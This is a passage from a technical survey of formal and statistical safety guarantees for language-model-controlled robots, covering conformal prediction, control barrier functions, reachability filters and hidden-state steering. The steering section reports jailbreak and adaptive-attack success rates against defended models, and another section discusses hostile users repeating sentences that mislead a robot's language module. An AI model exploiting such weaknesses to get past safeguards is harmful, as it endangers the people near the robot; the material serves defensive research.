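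The checker must also be reliable. In the 2025 contest for neural network verification tools, three of the seven tools gave incorrect results or failed to supply a required counterexample. One of the three relies on sampling, so its claims of safety are not proofs. Kaulen and colleagues also found that rounding errors could make a counterexample valid on one computer and invalid on another. Lean reduces the risk of such errors because a small core program checks every step of a proof exactly.

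The language model must also have no control over what is being proved. In *LLM2Cert*, it may write the certificate and the proof, but the motion model, the unsafe set and the theorem stay fixed. In a robot like NARRATE, however, the language model writes the constraint that defines what counts as unsafe. A proof that the arm stays within 10 cm of the mug can therefore be valid even if that constraint is wrong.

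### Comparing a formula with what the person meant

None of these checks can detect that the model wrote 6 cm when the person said 10 cm, because the person's wish exists only as a sentence and some unspoken assumptions. If there were also a trusted formula for that wish, a program could compare the model's formula with it. Research on generating optimisation problems with language models provides methods for this comparison.

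Comparing the text of two formulas is unreliable because formulas that look different, such as 0.01 − ‖p − m‖² ≤ 0 and 0.1 − ‖p − m‖ ≤ 0, can permit the same positions. Comparing the lowest achievable cost is also unreliable, since (x − 1)² and (x + 1)² both have a minimum of zero, but the robot goes to 1 under the first and −1 under the second. *SOVER* (2026) therefore compares the sets of best solutions, using a language model to match up the variables and an SMT solver to check the result.

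Even this comparison is too weak for a robot. If the best path never comes near the mug, a 10 cm constraint and a 5 cm constraint give the same best plan, but a disturbance could push the gripper to a place that only the 10 cm constraint forbids. To be faithful, the generated constraints must forbid every movement that the trusted ones forbid.

EquivaMap, a 2025 method by Zhai and colleagues, uses a language model to match the variables of two problems and then tests the match. *FLARE* (2026) points out that this test covers only the case the solver has just solved. Suppose x is the gripper's position and m is the mug's, both in metres. When the mug is at 0.2, the constraints x ≥ 0.3 and x ≥ m + 0.1 agree, but if someone moves the mug to 0.4, the first lets the gripper run into it. *FLARE* instead uses automated theorem proving to verify the formulation in general. *ModelEquivBench* (2026)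 separately checks several relations between a generated problem and a reference, and leaves a relation undecided when it cannot determine whether it holds. This suits safety better than a single verdict of "equivalent" or "not equivalent", because only some differences are dangerous.

These methods all need a reference formulation to compare against. Engineers can write one for each sentence in a test set and use them to measure how often a language module makes mistakes. When a person gives a new instruction at home, there is no reference formulation, so the robot has to rely on indirect evidence.

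*Back-translation* is one source of such evidence. A second language model, which has not seen the instruction, describes the formula in plain English, and a program or a person compares the description with the instruction. The reversed constraint would be described as "stay within 10 cm of the mug", which is plainly wrong. But back-translation can't reveal a requirement that is missing from both the instruction and the formula, such as keeping the pan level. The second model might also describe what the formula was probably meant to do, which would hide the error. With templates, an ordinary program can produce the description, which removes that risk.

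Another source is *several independent translations*. Three language models translate the same instruction, and a solver checks whether the resulting constraints permit the same movements. Like failed calls, the models' errors may be correlated, because language models learn from similar text and can miss the same things. If 2% of instructions mislead all three, they will all be wrong at least 2% of the time, however rarely each makes other mistakes. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing. Disagreement is more informative, because the solver can return a specific movement that one translation permits and another forbids.

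The system can ask the person about such a movement. "May the gripper pass 7 cm from the mug?" is easier to answer than "Is 0.0036 − ‖p − m‖² ≤ 0 correct?", and a "no" shows that the formula's 6 cm minimum distance is too small.

The last resort is *human approval*. In the system built by Pershing and colleagues, the operator sees each proposed command and types "y" or "n" before the controller receives it. This did not prevent the problem with the temperature limit. To object, the operator would have had to know that the command for a temperature range sets a soft limit, which is the kind of expertise the system was supposed to make unnecessary. In another test, the operator asked for no overshoot, and the model sent several redundant commands along with the one that mattered, making the important one easier to miss. A clearer display would state the consequence in words, for example "the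 temperature may exceed 42 °C for short periods", or draw the forbidden region around the mug. Even then, operators can easily overlook a missing requirement that they took for granted.

Published error rates give only a rough idea of how often these safeguards would be needed. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues reported two failures in 60 trials, but they used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. In much more recent tests by Cao and colleagues, 42 of 105 problems remained unsolved after one attempt. However, writing a certificate is harder than writing a distance constraint, and a problem can remain unsolved even when the formula is correct. Neither figure measures how often a current model omits something that a person took for granted.

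## How far the language model's error rate can be bounded

Engineers have to measure a language module's error rate by testing it on instructions whose correct formulas they know, and the number of tests limits how tightly they can bound that rate. For example, NARRATE's 50 Stack runs were only enough to show that its collision rate was below about 11%.

A module that writes a wrong formula with probability p gets n independent instructions right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% when n exceeds about 3/p. Engineers therefore need 299 tests without an error to claim, with 95% confidence, an error rate below 1%, and about 30,000 to claim a rate below 0.01%. If one test fails, they need 473 tests instead of 299 to make the 1% claim.

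The claim also assumes that future instructions come from the same mix as the test instructions. Suppose a module gets 0.1% of ordinary instructions wrong and 5% of those that involve hot liquids. If a tenth of the test instructions involve hot liquids, the overall error rate is 0.59%. In a café where half the instructions do, the same module's error rate is 2.55%. If engineers repeat one sentence 300 times with the cubes in new positions, they learn a lot about the controller but test the language module on only that sentence.

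An average error rate also can't be used to identify which formula is wrong. For that, the robot needs an uncertainty estimate for each instruction and a way to turn that estimate into a guarantee.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that uses a model's confidence scores, even badly wrong ones, to build a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose a person says "keep away from my mug" in a kitchen with several mugs. The language model gives each mug a confidence score between 0 and 1.

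1. Engineers collect a *calibration set* of N earlier instructions with the right answer to each. In this example, N is 9.
2. They give each of these instructions a *score*, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer. The nine scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.60 and 0.85.
3. They choose a miss rate ε, here 20%, and take the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This is position 8, so the *quantile* q is 0.60.
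4. For a new instruction, the *prediction set* C contains every answer whose confidence is at least 1 − q, which is 0.40.

The guarantee is

P(the right answer is in C) ≥ 1 − ε.

If the model gives the blue mug a confidence of 0.90, the set contains only that mug and the robot can go ahead. If the blue mug gets 0.50 and the red one 0.45, the set contains both and the robot has to ask.

The proof only involves counting. The new instruction also has a score, which is still unknown. If the ten instructions are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The set misses the right answer only if the new score takes ninth or tenth place, which has a probability of 20%. This holds even if the model's confidences are inaccurate, but the sets then become larger and the robot asks more often.

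The size of the calibration set limits how low a miss rate engineers can choose. The lowest is 10% with nine examples, 1% with 99 and 0.1% with 999. A 1% rate takes fewer examples than the 299 tests needed above because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, and an unlucky set can give a higher miss rate. To be 99% confident that the set they actually collected keeps the miss rate to 15% or less, engineers with 400 examples must calibrate for about 11%.

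### A robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this version in KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask a person. Google's PaLM 2 language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model's probabilities for the five option letters serve as its confidences. If exactly one option passes the threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, a person chooses. One test instruction was to put "the bowl" in the microwave, with a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

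The comparison method in the table adds up the model's raw confidences until they reach a chosen total, without conformal calibration. Ren and colleagues set that total so that both methods would plan correctly at the same rate.

| Robot's task | Method | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Runs with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food in several steps | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
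| Sorting food in several steps | Raw confidences | – | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food in several steps | Never asks | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Clearing a kitchen counter | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Clearing a kitchen counter | Raw confidences | – | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Clearing a kitchen counter | Never asks | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The share of correct plans met the target in both tasks, but much of that success came from human help. In the kitchen, 87% of the robot's plans were correct, but it completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of plan. It assumes that the robot can carry out the plan and that the text given to the language model describes every relevant object.

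A current model would probably need less help than PaLM 2 did, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the model. In a test with GPT-3.5, 87% of the plans were still correct, although the model's bias towards the last two options meant that the system asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with PaLM 2.

### From a choice of plans to a formula

KnowNo picks from five options, whereas a language module can write any number of formulas. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds a temporal-logic formula one symbol at a time. At each step, the program queries GPT-4o ten times for the next symbol. It merges synonyms such as "car" and "vehicle", then uses each symbol's share of the valid answers as its confidence. If several symbols pass the threshold, the program runs the same query on a second model, DeepSeek V3, and keeps only the symbols that pass for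 both models. If more than one is left, the user chooses.

According to the theorem, the finished formula has the same meaning as the instruction with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the user chose. The tests used 1,000 delivery instructions, with 200 for calibration and 20 for testing in each of ten rounds. Sundarsingh and colleagues then tried the system on unfamiliar kinds of tasks, such as relaying messages and greeting people, without recalibrating it.

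| Target | Correct, familiar tasks | Formulas needing the user, familiar | Correct, unfamiliar tasks | Formulas needing the user, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

On familiar tasks, the success rates are close to their targets. A version that always took GPT-4o's most frequent answer got 87.4% right. Without the second model, the user had to help with 30% to 36.5% of the formulas. Because the test is small, an observed rate of 198 correct formulas in 200 is compatible with a true rate from 96.4% to 99.9%. Ten rounds of 20 tests can only produce rates that are multiples of 0.5%, so the printed rates for familiar tasks must come from a slightly different count.

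Most of the mistakes were misplaced brackets. For "go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o wrote a formula that requires the robot to be at the monument at every moment, including before it sets off. The correct formula requires it to stay only after it has taken the picture. A feasibility check would catch this mistake whenever the robot starts away from the monument.

### Refusing instead of asking

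The robot can also decline an instruction when it is in doubt. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents such a rule, which can be added to any program that translates language into temporal logic. Its score combines back-translation with the agreement among five translations of the instruction, which here all come from the same model.

The rule accepts every formula whose score is below a threshold. Engineers set the threshold as high as possible while

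(wrong formulas accepted in calibration + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With n = 200 calibration examples and an error budget α of 5%, the threshold may let through at most nine wrong formulas. If no threshold meets this condition, the system refuses every instruction. Under the theorem, the system will accept a wrong formula for at most 5% of all instructions, on average.

This share is taken over all instructions, including refused ones, so the error rate among accepted formulas can be higher. In one test, GPT-5.2 translated instructions into signal temporal logic after seeing twenty examples, and 48% of its formulas were wrong. With a budget of 10%, the rule accepted 34.7% of the instructions, so the guarantee allows up to 29% of the accepted formulas to be wrong, and only accepted formulas move the robot. With a translator trained for the task, which was wrong about 15% of the time, the rule accepted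 88.9% of the instructions and the corresponding limit was 11%.

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains why the error rate among accepted answers is harder to control. The usual proof requires the loss to move in only one direction as the threshold rises, but this error rate falls with each additional correct answer accepted and rises with each wrong one. An earlier method, COIN, controls the rate by putting an upper confidence limit on it, much like the binomial limits above.

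Asking for a formula again is an unreliable way to check it. Wang and colleagues found that when repeated translations agreed, the formula was still wrong 37.5% of the time. The two checks worked better together than either alone because they tend to miss different mistakes.

### Calibrating a generated constraint

The same method can also produce a safety margin for the distances and other numbers a controller needs. Suppose a template reads "keep at least [distance] from [object]", and engineers have 99 instructions with the distances people intended. For each instruction, they compute the *shortfall*, which is the intended distance minus the one the language model wrote. If they allow a miss rate of 5%, they take the 95th smallest shortfall. If this is 2 cm, the program adds 2 cm to every distance the model writes. On average, at least 95% of new instructions will then get a constraint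 at least as strict as the person intended.

This provides the kind of bound on the language model's error that Du and Chan's stability argument needs, but only for errors that have a size. If the model names the wrong mug or omits the constraint, no extra distance corrects the mistake, so the shortfall is infinite. If this happens in more than four of the 99 cases, the margin becomes infinite too, and the program has to refuse every instruction or accept a higher miss rate.

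Control researchers already use conformal prediction to set other margins. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) tightens the planner's constraints to cover the difference between predicted and real motion. *When Environments Shift* (2026) puts conformal prediction regions for the robot's surroundings into a model predictive controller, and proves that the robot stays safe with a chosen probability if the controller's optimization problem has a solution at every step. Both methods assume that the original constraints are correct.

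*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes a system in which a model that reads text and images checks a robot's plan, corrects it if necessary and rebuilds the list of written safety rules that apply. The system adds newly found rules to a shared collection and learns from validated corrections. This should lower the rate of missing rules, but engineers would still need labelled tests to bound that rate.

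### Instructions that differ from the calibration set

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in a home. On the unfamiliar tasks in the table above, the system's success rate was about 15 percentage points below each target. It asked the user about only a few more formulas than before, so the prediction sets were little help in detecting the problem. Changing the language model or prompt can have the same effect, because the old scores don't describe the new system.

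One response is to refuse instructions that look unusual. Wang and colleagues refuse a new instruction if it is too far from a set of reference instructions. They calibrated the threshold on instructions of one difficulty level, with a 10% budget for accepted errors, and tested it on other levels. Without the filter, the rate of accepted errors exceeded 10% in four of the six mismatched pairs, according to their table (their text counts slightly differently). The filter brought three of these below 10%. It had no effect on the worst, at 15.1%, because the medium instructions in that test did not look unusual next to the hard ones used for calibration. The filter also refused up to 39.5% of instructions, including many that the model had translated correctly.

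Engineers can also recalibrate with examples from the new setting. Labelling 400 examples for KnowNo took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks. That is little work for a factory but a lot to ask of every household. The guarantee does not apply until the new labels are ready.

*Adaptive* methods adjust the working miss rate ε(t) after every instruction:

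ε(t+1) = ε(t) + γ · (ε − e(t)).

Here ε is the target, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and e(t) is 1 if the prediction set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.95 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.05 points. These changes cancel out when one set in twenty misses.

This method works for any sequence of instructions, exchangeable or not. After T instructions, the average miss rate is within about 1/(γT) of the target. With γ = 0.01, that is ten percentage points after 1,000 instructions and one point after 10,000. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) uses a related method for language-model agents that answer multi-step questions, and cuts their costs by up to 30% at the target reliability. To use this method, a robot would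 have to find out after every instruction whether the right formula was in its set. It would also become more cautious only after a miss, which is acceptable if the miss results in a badly stacked cube but not if it results in a collision with a child.

### Averages over easy and dangerous instructions

Even with perfect exchangeability, 95% coverage is an average over instructions. If a tenth of the instructions are about hot liquids, the sets could contain the right answer for only half of those and for all the rest, and coverage would still be 95%. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that, without strong assumptions, no method can achieve exact coverage for each prompt from a finite number of examples.

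Engineers can calibrate separately for groups they have chosen in advance, such as hot liquids, blades and people within reach. Each group then needs its own examples. Bounding the miss rate at 1% in each of 20 groups takes at least 1,980 examples in total, and some of the most dangerous instructions are also the rarest. The groups also have to include the hazard in question, so engineers must foresee it, just as they must when they write a list of fixed constraints.

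### Wrong labels and several right answers

A conformal guarantee bounds how often the robot will disagree with the people who labelled the calibration set. If those people make mistakes, the robot can repeat them and still meet its target. Sundarsingh and colleagues print the instruction "never pick up crate 8" with a formula that means "never go near crate 8" under their own naming rules, though this may only be a misprint. The benchmark that Wang and colleagues used has a larger problem, because 114 of its instructions appear with conflicting reference formulas.

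Labelling is also the bottleneck for conformal guarantees on open-ended text, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026). Even the machine-checked proofs from *FLARE* depend on someone translating the problems faithfully into the prover's language. Omissions are the most serious errors for safety. If the person who labels "bring the pan to the stove" forgets that the pan must stay level, a formula that lets it tilt counts as correct, and adding calibration data won't fix the mistake.

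Many instructions have more than one right answer. If a person asks for a soda, either of two cans may be acceptable. Ren and colleagues therefore require the prediction set to contain at least one acceptable option. Sundarsingh and colleagues choose the formula that GPT-4o produces most readily among those with the same meaning.

Ambiguity is harder to deal with. One of their test instructions is to avoid region 5 until the robot reaches street 4 "while delivering" a package. This could mean that the delivery may begin at any time, or only once the robot has reached street 4. They labelled the first reading as correct but acknowledge that the guarantee may not hold for a user who means the second. A household would ideally calibrate the robot on its own members' instructions.

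### Long tasks

Misses add up over the steps of a task, as they do over repeated calls to the language model. If coverage is 95% at each of ten steps, coverage of the whole task could be as low as 50%. The steps also aren't exchangeable, because what the robot does at one step changes what it faces at the next.

KnowNo and ConformalNL2LTL both use *sequence-level calibration*, which treats a whole task as one example. The task's score is the score of its worst step. If the model's confidence in the right answer is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 at three steps, the score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The program then applies one threshold at every step. If the right answer passes at the least confident step, it passes at all the others too, so the coverage applies to the whole task.

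The weakest step therefore determines the threshold for every step, which makes the prediction sets larger. In the food-sorting task, KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps. The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly, which is less likely when the robot asks this often. The calibration tasks also have to be as long and varied as the real ones.

### Users who want the robot to fail

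If 1% of the sentences people normally use mislead the language model, a hostile user who finds one can keep repeating it, and the error rate for that user's instructions is then 100%. Calibration on ordinary instructions does not bound this rate, because a hostile user does not choose sentences at random. A filter for unusual instructions stops only attacks that look unusual. An adaptive method would enlarge its prediction sets, but only after the first successful attacks, and the robot may then ask the hostile user for help.

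### Steering the model's hidden states

Other researchers try to stop bad output while the language model is still generating it. Cheng and NARRATE co-author Amo Alonso took this approach in 2024, as did Tran, Verma and colleagues in *BarrierSteer* (2026). For every token, each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. The sequence of these lists resembles the path of a machine through its state space, so control theory offers ways to keep it inside a safe region.

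Tran and colleagues first train a small network b on the hidden states of safe and unsafe responses. They want b(h) to be at least zero for a safe hidden state h and negative for an unsafe one. While the model writes, the program checks each new state h(t). If b is negative there, the program replaces the latest change in the hidden state with the most similar change u that satisfies

∇b(h(t)) · u + α · b(h(t)) ≥ 0.

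The gradient ∇b is the direction in which b increases fastest. Here α sets the strength of the correction, and it is 0.01 in the main experiments. Suppose the hidden state is a single number and b(h) = h. If the state is about to move from 0.5 to −0.2, the program moves it to 0.502 instead, which is safe. If it is already at −0.5 and about to move to −0.6, the program moves it to −0.494, which is still unsafe. A state outside the safe region moves back by only about 1% of the remaining distance per token.

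The theorem states that a hidden state inside the learned region stays there and that one outside moves towards it. It assumes that b is smooth and that a simple linear model describes how the hidden state changes over one token. The experiments measured how often attackers could make four small language models produce harmful text.

| Model | Nine known attacks, before | Nine known attacks, after | Adaptive attack, before | Adaptive attack, after |
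|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% |

The training data included examples of the nine known attacks, though for different harmful requests. The adaptive attack, which was left out of training, searches for prompts that defeat the defended model. It still succeeded more than half the time against Gemma, so a theorem about hidden states does not rule out frequent failures in the text. Strengthening the correction by raising α to 0.1 on Qwen2 halved the adaptive attack's success rate, but increased the share of harmless requests the model refused from 29% to 60%. Even at the standard setting, steering lowered Qwen2's score on a test of school mathematics from 25% to 13%, which would be a serious drawback in a model that has to write formulas.

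A safe hidden state also does not guarantee a safe formula, because the model passes the state through further layers and then picks the next token, usually with some randomness. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies to hidden states, not to the text. The guarantee also depends on whether b has captured the intended idea of safety.

For a generated constraint, b would be harder to learn than for harmful text. Suppose the model writes the 10 cm constraint for either the left mug or the right mug. Given the same prompt, the two formulas have the same tokens, and so the same hidden states, until the mug's name appears. The training method gives every token of a response the same label, so it would label these shared states safe in one example and unsafe in the other. The correct mug may also depend on which one holds hot tea. If the prompt doesn't include that fact, the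 hidden states are the same either way, and no region can separate the correct formula from the incorrect one.

The learned function b could still be useful as a score. Engineers could compute b for every formula in a labelled calibration set and use the rule from SCP-NL2TL to set the threshold below which the robot should refuse. The bound on accepted errors would then come from the labelled formulas and would hold even if b contained no information about mugs, but in that case the robot would refuse far more instructions than necessary.

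## Safety filters that do not trust the language model

A *safety filter* checks commands just before they reach the motors, whereas steering acts inside the language model. The filter passes safe commands and replaces unsafe ones. Engineers set its limits in advance, and the proof of safety holds for any proposed command, whether it results from a sensible plan, a reversed sign or a hostile user. The proof therefore needs no estimate of the language model's error rate. It covers only the limits the engineers set, and only while its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings are true.

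### Control barrier functions

A filter has to act before the robot reaches a limit, and a *control barrier function* h determines how early. It is zero or more in the safe states and negative in all others. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that in every state some permitted input u satisfies

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the limit, only slowly close to it, and not at all at the limit. Ames and colleagues prove that if a controller's inputs always satisfy this condition and vary smoothly enough with the state, a robot that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

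For most robots the condition is linear in u, so the filter can solve a small *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The filter finds the safe command closest to the proposed command u′ by minimising ‖u − u′‖² subject to the condition above.

Suppose the input is a cart's speed v towards a wall, h is the distance d to the wall, and α(h) = 2h. Because d falls at the rate v, the condition becomes v ≤ 2d. If the language module keeps commanding 1 m/s, the filter passes the command unchanged until the cart is 50 cm from the wall. At 30 cm, it limits the speed to 0.6 m/s. The distance is 6.8 cm one second after the filter starts limiting the speed and 0.9 cm after two seconds, and it never reaches zero.

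A real cart cannot change its speed instantly. If it can brake at 2 m/s² and approaches at 3 m/s, this filter first intervenes 1.5 m from the wall. The cart needs 2.25 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 1.7 m/s. Ames and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to define h as the smallest distance to the wall that would occur if the cart braked fully from now on. For this cart, h = d − v²/4. If a is the acceleration towards the wall and α(h) = 4h, the condition becomes

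a ≤ 8h/v − 2.

At 1 m/s and 60 cm from the wall, the cart may still accelerate at up to 0.8 m/s². At the same speed, it must brake at 1.2 m/s² or more at 35 cm, and at the full 2 m/s² at 25 cm. Full braking satisfies the condition in every safe state, so the quadratic program has a solution in all of them. For an arm with many joints, h rarely has such a simple formula. Engineers can simulate the braking manoeuvre instead, but the filter also needs the gradient of h, which takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables.

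### Predictive filters

A predictive filter needs no formula for h, because it searches for a fallback at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed one for robots that learn by trial and error. The filter looks for a plan u(0), …, u(N−1) that satisfies all constraints and ends in a terminal set where a known controller can keep the robot safe. Among such plans, it chooses the one that minimises

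‖u′ − u(0)‖,

and the robot applies u(0). If the proposed command u′ leaves a fallback, the minimum is zero and the command passes unchanged. Unlike the cost in ordinary MPC, this cost contains nothing about the task.

Suppose the cart is 40 cm from the wall and moving towards it at 1 m/s. The filter uses steps of 0.1 seconds and a horizon of six steps, and its terminal set contains the states in which the cart is at rest. The language module sends a command to coast. After one step of coasting, the cart would be 30 cm from the wall and could stop within 25 cm, so the filter allows the command. The module then sends the same command again, but another step of coasting would leave the cart 20 cm away and unable to stop in time. The filter instead applies the mildest braking that still leaves a fallback, 1 m/s². This leaves the cart 20.5 cm away at 0.9 m/s, from where it can stop just as it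 touches the wall. An engineer who wants the cart to stop short of the wall would add a margin to the constraint.

If the solver finds no full-length plan, the filter uses the rest of its last plan, as an MPC controller can use the shifted plan. The admission test for new problems relies on the same kind of fallback, but it accepts or rejects a whole problem, whereas the filter can make a small change to a single command.

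Wabersich and Zeilinger also cover models learned from data. They tighten the constraints to allow for model error and prove that the robot satisfies the original constraints at all times with a chosen probability, provided that the error is small enough and an initial plan exists. In a simulation, a program had to learn to swing a pendulum from hanging (0°) to upright (180°) without passing 185°. With the filter, it succeeded after eight attempts (about 30 seconds of motion) and never broke a limit, whereas it broke at least one without the filter.

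### Checking GPT-4o's commands with reachable sets

*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for robots that take their commands directly from GPT-4o. The prompt contains the robot's position and heading, its range-sensor readings and the distance to the goal. The model outputs a forward speed and a turning rate for each of the next few steps. The filter computes everywhere this plan could take the robot, changes the plan if the robot could hit an obstacle, and sends the first step to the motors.

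It represents sets of states as *zonotopes*. A zonotope consists of all points

c + Gβ, with every entry of β between −1 and 1.

The vector c is the centre, and each column of G, called a *generator*, is a direction in which the set extends. With centre (2, 1) and generators (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.1), the zonotope is a rectangle 0.6 wide and 0.2 high. A third generator (0.1, 0.1) turns it into a hexagon. To add an error set to a zonotope, a program adds the two centres and combines their generators into one list. To apply a linear motion model, the program multiplies the centre and generators by a matrix. Both operations are exact and fast. Obstacles are *constrained zonotopes*, which also impose linear equations on β and can represent any convex shape with flat sides.

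The filter has no equations of motion. Hafez and colleagues instead recorded 600 steps of driving in an empty space, with the state, the command and the next state at each step. For each planned step, the program fits a linear model M to these records around the planned state and command. It then computes the next reachable set R(j+1) from the current set R(j) and the command u(j):

R(j+1) = M(R(j), u(j)) + W + Z₁ + Z₂.

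W bounds the random noise. Z₁ covers the linear model's errors on the recorded steps. Z₂ covers states that lie between the recorded ones, and extends by Lδ/2 in each direction. The *Lipschitz constant* L is the most that the next state can change per unit of change in the state and command. Every possible combination of state and command is within δ of a recorded one.

Suppose a robot moves along a line in steps of half a second. Its starting position is known to within 1 cm, and the three error sets together add 1 cm on each side per step. The language model plans three steps at 0.2 m/s. The reachable sets run from 8 to 12 cm, from 17 to 23 cm and from 26 to 34 cm. If a box extends from 33 to 43 cm, the third set overlaps it.

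The program detects the overlap by solving a linear program. The third reachable set is 30 + 4β₁ and the box is 38 + 5β₂. To make the two expressions equal, at least one coefficient must have a magnitude of 0.89 or more. Hafez and colleagues call this minimum v*. It is below 1, so the sets share a point. If the last two speeds fall to 0.18 m/s, the third set's centre moves to 28 cm, v* rises to 1.11 and the overlap disappears.

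To find such a change, the program calculates how v* depends on each command, moves the commands in the direction that raises v*, and clips them to the permitted range. The published update rule, probably because of a misprint, subtracts the gradient of v* instead of adding it, which would move the robot towards the obstacle. Even with this error, the program would reject an unsafe plan, because it checks the adjusted plan again before using it. If no adjusted plan passes this check within one time step, the robot follows its last safe plan.

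The proof that the robot stays safe is by induction:

1. At the start, the robot is in a safe state and can brake and stay there. It therefore has a safe plan.
2. Suppose that at step k it has a safe plan that ends with the robot at rest.
3. If a new plan passes the check, its reachable sets contain every state the robot could be in, and none of them overlaps an obstacle. It also ends at rest, so the robot has a new safe plan.
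4. If no new plan passes, the rest of the old plan is still safe. When it ends, the robot stands still.
5. Either way, the robot has a safe plan at step k+1.

This argument holds regardless of what GPT-4o wrote. If the model produced only dangerous plans that the program could not repair, the robot would stop and stay where it was.

To save time, the published algorithm checks a plan only when an obstacle is within a set distance. It doesn't ensure that this distance is long enough for the robot to carry out one unchecked step and then stop, so engineers must do that themselves. At 0.5 m/s with half-second steps, the distance must be at least 25 cm plus the braking distance.

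Hafez and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, among blocks and in a furnished house. They also tested it on a real JetRacer, a model car tracked by ten motion-capture cameras. They report no collisions. The table shows how many seconds the reachability analysis for the TurtleBot3 took on an ordinary laptop processor.

| Obstacles | 3 planned steps | 5 planned steps | 10 planned steps |
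|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

Even the slowest check took a third of the time needed to get a plan, because OpenAI's service allowed at most 1.5 plans per second. An alternative filter that looked only one step ahead had to keep the robot 50 cm from obstacles instead of 10 cm, and still let it collide in some cases. Hafez and colleagues do not say how many runs they made, so the absence of collisions with their filter gives no bound on the collision rate. They report that some prompts led to no successful plan. When that happens, the robot fails its task, but the filter still keeps it safe.

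### What the reachability proof assumes

*Static obstacles.* Step 4 of the proof reuses an old plan, which is safe only if nothing has moved into its path. A person walking at 1 m/s covers 50 cm in half a second. Engineers can also compute a reachable set for the person, containing everywhere the person could walk during the plan, and keep the robot's reachable set from overlapping it. In a narrow corridor, the person's set soon fills the whole width, so the robot has to wait.

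*Instant and complete sensing.* The TurtleBot3's range sensor measures distances in a single horizontal plane, with beams 5 degrees apart. One metre away, neighbouring beams are almost 9 cm apart, so a chair leg 3 cm wide can stand between them. A beam is certain to hit the leg only within about 34 cm. The sensor cannot detect a tabletop above the plane of the beams at any distance. Hafez and colleagues note that engineers can compute a minimum detection distance from the robot's top speed and braking distance, but this helps only with obstacles that the sensor can detect.

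Relying on the ability to brake and stay put suits a wheeled robot on a level floor, but not a drone, which has to keep flying, or an arm that has to turn off a stove.

*A Lipschitz constant estimated from data.* The program estimates L from the steepest change in the recorded steps, but a steeper change may lie between them. If the estimate is 1, the true value is 3 and δ is 0.04, the allowance is 2 cm when it should be 6 cm. The 600 recorded steps are also sparse. The motion depends on heading, speed and turning rate, though not on position, and an even grid of 600 points over three quantities has only about eight values of each. The steps were also recorded on one floor with one load, so if the wheels slip on a wet patch, the computed set may no longer contain the robot. A generous safety factor on L reduces the risk, but makes the sets larger and causes more plans to be refused. More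 data allows a smaller δ, but no finite amount of data can prove that L is large enough.

### Text2Interaction: a shield for contact with people

A robot that hands tools to someone can't always treat people as obstacles to avoid. *Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to determine how the robot behaves around a person, and a verified controller to limit what the robot can do. GPT-4 turns one instruction, such as a request for a screwdriver with its handle towards the user, into a sequence of actions, preference functions in Python and settings for the safety controller.

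A preference function rates a possible movement from 0 to 1, and the planner multiplies this rating by the estimated probability that the movement will work. Multiplying prevents a high value of one factor from hiding a low value of the other. For example, a movement with a 95% chance of success and a rating of 0.2 has a higher sum but a lower product than one with a 55% chance and a rating of 0.55.

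The safety controller, or *shield*, has three modes. Thumm and colleagues state that it complies with ISO 10218-2 and ISO/TS 15066, two standards for robots near people.

| Mode | What the shield guarantees |
|---|---|
| Stop | The robot is at rest before any contact with a person can occur |
| Contact | The robot may touch a person, but only at low speed |
| Compliant | The force between the gripper and the person stays low |

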